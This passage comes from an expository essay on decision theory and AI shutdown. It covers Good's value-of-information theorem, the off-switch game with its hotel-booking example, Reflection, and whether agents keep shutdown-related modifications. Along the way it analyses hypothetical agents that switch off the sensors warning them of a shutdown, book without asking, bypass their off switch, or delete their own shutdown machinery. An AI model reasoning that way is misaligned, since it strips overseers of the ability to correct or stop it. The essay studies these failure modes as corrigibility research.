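The agent's owner is less safe, because the agent accepts the gamble that gains 1 if the button is not pressed and loses 100 if it is. A trader who agrees that the probability of a press is 50 per cent expects to make 49.5 each time. Over 20 separate runs, he loses money only if the button is never pressed, which has a probability of about one in a million. The version whose compensation changes during the run also fails by its own standard, because it would pay to bind its later self.

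### Free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that conditionalises. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out his assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility, will learn exactly one event from a partition E₁, …, Eₙ, and is certain that it will conditionalise. Learning is free and changes neither the agent's options nor its utilities.

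Let f* be the best act if the agent chooses now. Its expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each piece of news:

EU(f*) = Σ P(Eᵢ) · EU(f* given Eᵢ) ≤ Σ P(Eᵢ) · max over f of EU(f given Eᵢ)

The right-hand side is the value of learning first and then choosing. The inequality holds because, whichever Eᵢ the agent learns, the best act is then at least as good as f*. The two sides are equal only if f* remains optimal whatever the agent learns. For the walker with the umbrella, looking out of the window raised expected utility from 8 to 8.75, so looking was worth 0.75.

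An agent that would pay to avoid free evidence must therefore violate one of the assumptions. Suppose the risk-weighted agent in the Allais tree can commit now to the million or the gamble, or first hear whether it is in the 89 per cent branch. It takes the million if it commits now, but it will gamble in the other branch if it hears first, so it would pay 0.015 not to hear, the same amount it would pay to bind itself. If yellow pays 1, the cautious agent at Ellsberg's urn would likewise pay to name its colour before hearing whether the ball is yellow. Drawing on Buchak, Neth explains this behaviour in risk-averse agents by the special weight they give to the chance that the evidence will mislead them.

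A defender of these agents can answer that avoiding information is sensible for anyone who expects to misuse it. The news hurts the Allais agent only because the agent will abandon its plan after hearing it. Machina's agent keeps to the plan, so it has no reason to avoid the news. An agent that folds back would even pay for the news, because it values the tree at 1.003. The test therefore detects much the same fault as a test of dynamic consistency.

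Agents made indifferent to shutdown also differ in that they place no value on evidence that bears only on whether the button will be pressed, which is a separate problem. Suppose the precaution loses 1 if nobody presses the button and gains 3 if someone does. The probability of a press is 20 per cent, and a programmer approaches in 90 per cent of the cases with a press and 10 per cent of those without. An ordinary maximiser takes the precaution only if it sees the programmer, and expects to gain 0.18 × 3 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.46. Without the signal it would do nothing, so the signal is worth 0.46 to it. The compensated agent refuses the precaution whether or not it sees the programmer, and the causally indifferent agent accepts it in both cases, so the signal is worth nothing to either.

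Good's inequality still holds for the compensated agent if we use probabilities conditional on no press, but the two sides are equal for information that bears only on the press. The agent would therefore switch off the camera that shows the programmer approaching, or the receiver through which it learns of the press, to save a trivial amount of power. Information that also bears on normal operation, such as a report of a fault, keeps its value.

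### The off-switch game

Some researchers have tried to use the value of information to give an agent a reason to keep its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know how much utility U a certain action would bring her. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she lets it proceed when U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

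Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as high as both U and 0 in every case. It is positive if the robot thinks U might be either above or below zero.

Neth takes an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

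Waiting helps the robot only if the switch press carries information about U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, waiting would give the robot a mixture of E[U] and 0, which is never better than the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the indifference that Soares and colleagues found. They also accept that the human must be reasonably competent. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

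Neth's strongest objection is that the robot may receive the wrong answer. Alice might deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. With the range from −10 to 90, asking is worth

0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 · ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is above about 1.2 per cent, this is less than 40 and Rob books without asking. Neth points out that Rob would also do so at a lower error rate if he were more confident to begin with.

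This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring to Alice takes away Rob's option of ignoring her. If ε is 2 per cent, Rob would be willing to listen to her first, but would book the hotel even if she said no. So whether Rob defers depends on its prior, and Neth doubts that a prior over human preferences is any easier to get right than a reward function. Carey had made a related point about Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, which relies on the robot having the correct reward function and prior.

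Neth also argues that a robot may not value learning at all. It might weight the worst cases heavily, lack precise probabilities, or doubt that it will conditionalise, since doing so exactly is computationally intractable in general. These possibilities don't matter in the original game. If Alice's answer is always right and determines what happens, asking is at least as good as either alternative in every state, so even a risk-weighted robot will ask.

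Risk aversion can make a robot more willing to defer. With r(p) = p² and the same range, booking scores 23.3 and asking scores 24.3 if her answers are always right. Asking protects Rob from most of the bad outcomes, so it remains better until her error rate ε reaches about 2 per cent.

Private information causes problems even if both sides are perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant could run code on a human's computer. The human and the assistant share these payoffs, and all six combinations are equally likely. Shutting the assistant down gives 0.

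| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

The assistant sees which code it has. The human at first sees only whether her system is version 2.0 or older. In the best arrangement, the assistant always asks and the human allows the code only on version 2.0. This arrangement is worth 1 on average.

Now suppose she can tell 1.0 from 1.1. In the best arrangement, the assistant runs code A without asking, which is worth ⅔, and asks about code B, which she allows on 1.1 and 2.0, which is worth 2. If it asked about code A too, she would allow it on 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0, and code A would be worth only ⅓ on average. Better information raises the shared payoff from 1 to 4/3 but halves how often the assistant defers, so an agent can value information correctly and still bypass its off switch.

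### Trusting one's later probabilities

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a rational agent should defer to the probabilities it will have later. His Reflection principle is

P(A, given that my later probability for A is x) = x

The present probability of A must therefore equal the weighted average of its possible later probabilities. An agent that is certain it will conditionalise meets this requirement. In the example with the approaching programmer, the stated probability of a press is 0.2. It will rise to 0.69 with probability 0.26 and otherwise drop to 0.027, giving a weighted average of 0.2.

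Suppose the designer multiplies utilities after a press by ¼ and removes the multiplier once the programmer has either approached or stayed away. The agent's initial bets imply a probability of 0.059 for a press and 0.147 for an approach. The average of its later probabilities for a press is 0.147 × 0.69 + 0.853 × 0.027 = 0.125, more than twice its initial probability, so the probabilities inferred from its bets violate Reflection.

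The case for Reflection assumes that the later self knows more. This assumption is wrong if something other than evidence will change the later self's opinion. Christensen's example is a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it shouldn't become more confident now that they can fly. A designer's adjustment, like the drug, provides no evidence. An agent that knows it will act tomorrow as if a button press were impossible has learned nothing about whether anyone will press the button, so its probability of a press should remain 20 per cent today.

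Van Fraassen defended the principle by comparing a statement of probability to a promise. In his view, someone who expects to judge badly later isn't standing behind their own judgement, just as someone who says "I promise, but I probably won't do it" isn't promising. The argument may have some force for people who form their later opinions themselves, but it has little for an agent whose weights someone else will reset.

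Reflection is therefore a reasonable test of stated probabilities that an agent changes only in response to evidence, but not of the agent's decision weights. An agent that keeps the two separate can treat a coming change in its weights as a fact about its future behaviour, much as Ulysses treated the effect of the song. It may then try to prevent the change.

### Would the agent keep its modification?

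A capable agent might be able to edit its own program or build a successor. If it compares the possible versions by its current standard, it can be relied on to keep a modification only if it expects to do strictly worse without it.

The permanent multiplier passes this test. Without it, the agent would buy a backup after the programmer approaches, and the agent now considers that backup too expensive, so it keeps the multiplier. The compensated agent has no such reason to keep its shutdown behaviour, and neither does an agent with the unstable corrective reward. Carey points out that the detour around the shutdown button can also represent a system removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown.

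The agent in the Allais tree would like to change itself so that it is bound to its plan but keeps its uneven weights. This would end the conflict between its plan and its later choice without bringing it any closer to expected utility. It would not want to become an expected-utility maximiser, because a maximiser would also gamble at the later choice.

The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to keep its off switch only while it is uncertain about U, the utility of its action. When Rob's range of possible utilities shifted from [−40, 60] to [−10, 90], the gain from asking the human fell from 8 to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this gain approaches zero as the uncertainty disappears. A robot that thinks it knows U exactly will wait for the human only if it expects her to decide correctly.

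One objection to the stability test is that rewriting usually takes effort, and even a little effort is enough to deter an agent that gains nothing by the change. Thornley argues that an agent that wants helpers can easily copy itself exactly, and the copies will also be neutral about shutdown. To build an equally capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train one, and would then have to solve an alignment problem of its own.

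This protects modifications better when the agent copies itself than when it builds something new. A copy includes the shutdown behaviour automatically, but somebody has to write it into new software. Leaving it out therefore takes less work, as it did for the agent that programmed the construction machinery.

### Norms for agents or predictions about them

Philosophers mostly use these tests to decide which preferences are rational. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for three axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity and independence) and something close to one for continuity. Some AI researchers use the same arguments to predict how AI will behave. Riley Harris, summarising Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, traces this use to Omohundro and divides it into three claims, all of which Bales rejects: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation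 means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected-utility maximisers will do.

In the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley disputes the second claim. Writers often cite theorems as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility may choose a strategy worse than another available one. Thornley argues that the cited theorems don't prove this. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down.

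One commenter on the post replies that the theorems are real and relevant, and that completeness is a reasonable assumption. The commenter challenges Thornley to describe a situation in which a highly intelligent and economically useful system has incomplete preferences without being foolish. Thornley's later proposal for agents with no preference about how long they run can be read as an attempt to do so, though the agents trained so far are simple and operate in grid worlds.

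Thornley calls his approach constructive decision theory. Descriptive decision theory is about how agents actually behave, and normative decision theory is about how rational agents behave. Constructive decision theory is about how people want artificial agents to behave and how to build agents that behave that way. A designer can therefore choose axioms based on the behaviour they produce. If an agent violates independence but shuts down reliably, calling it irrational doesn't give the designer a reason to build a different one.

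This is a good answer to the claim that norms of rationality bind the designer, but it doesn't settle what the agent will become. An agent is under pressure to change if it loses by its own standard, notices the loss and can rewrite itself. The change need not make it an expected utility maximiser, as the Allais agent shows. Trainers can also put pressure on an agent, based on their own standard. If a compensated agent keeps accepting gambles that lose its owner 49.5 on average, its trainers will probably penalise it, which may weaken its indifference to the button.

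Neth also describes a dilemma for proofs about designed agents. Strong assumptions, such as certainty that the agent will conditionalise and perfect access to human preferences, support interesting guarantees but may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove little. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility. Thornley hopes to train agents to satisfy the conditions his theorems need, so his guarantees depend on how well that training works in untested settings.
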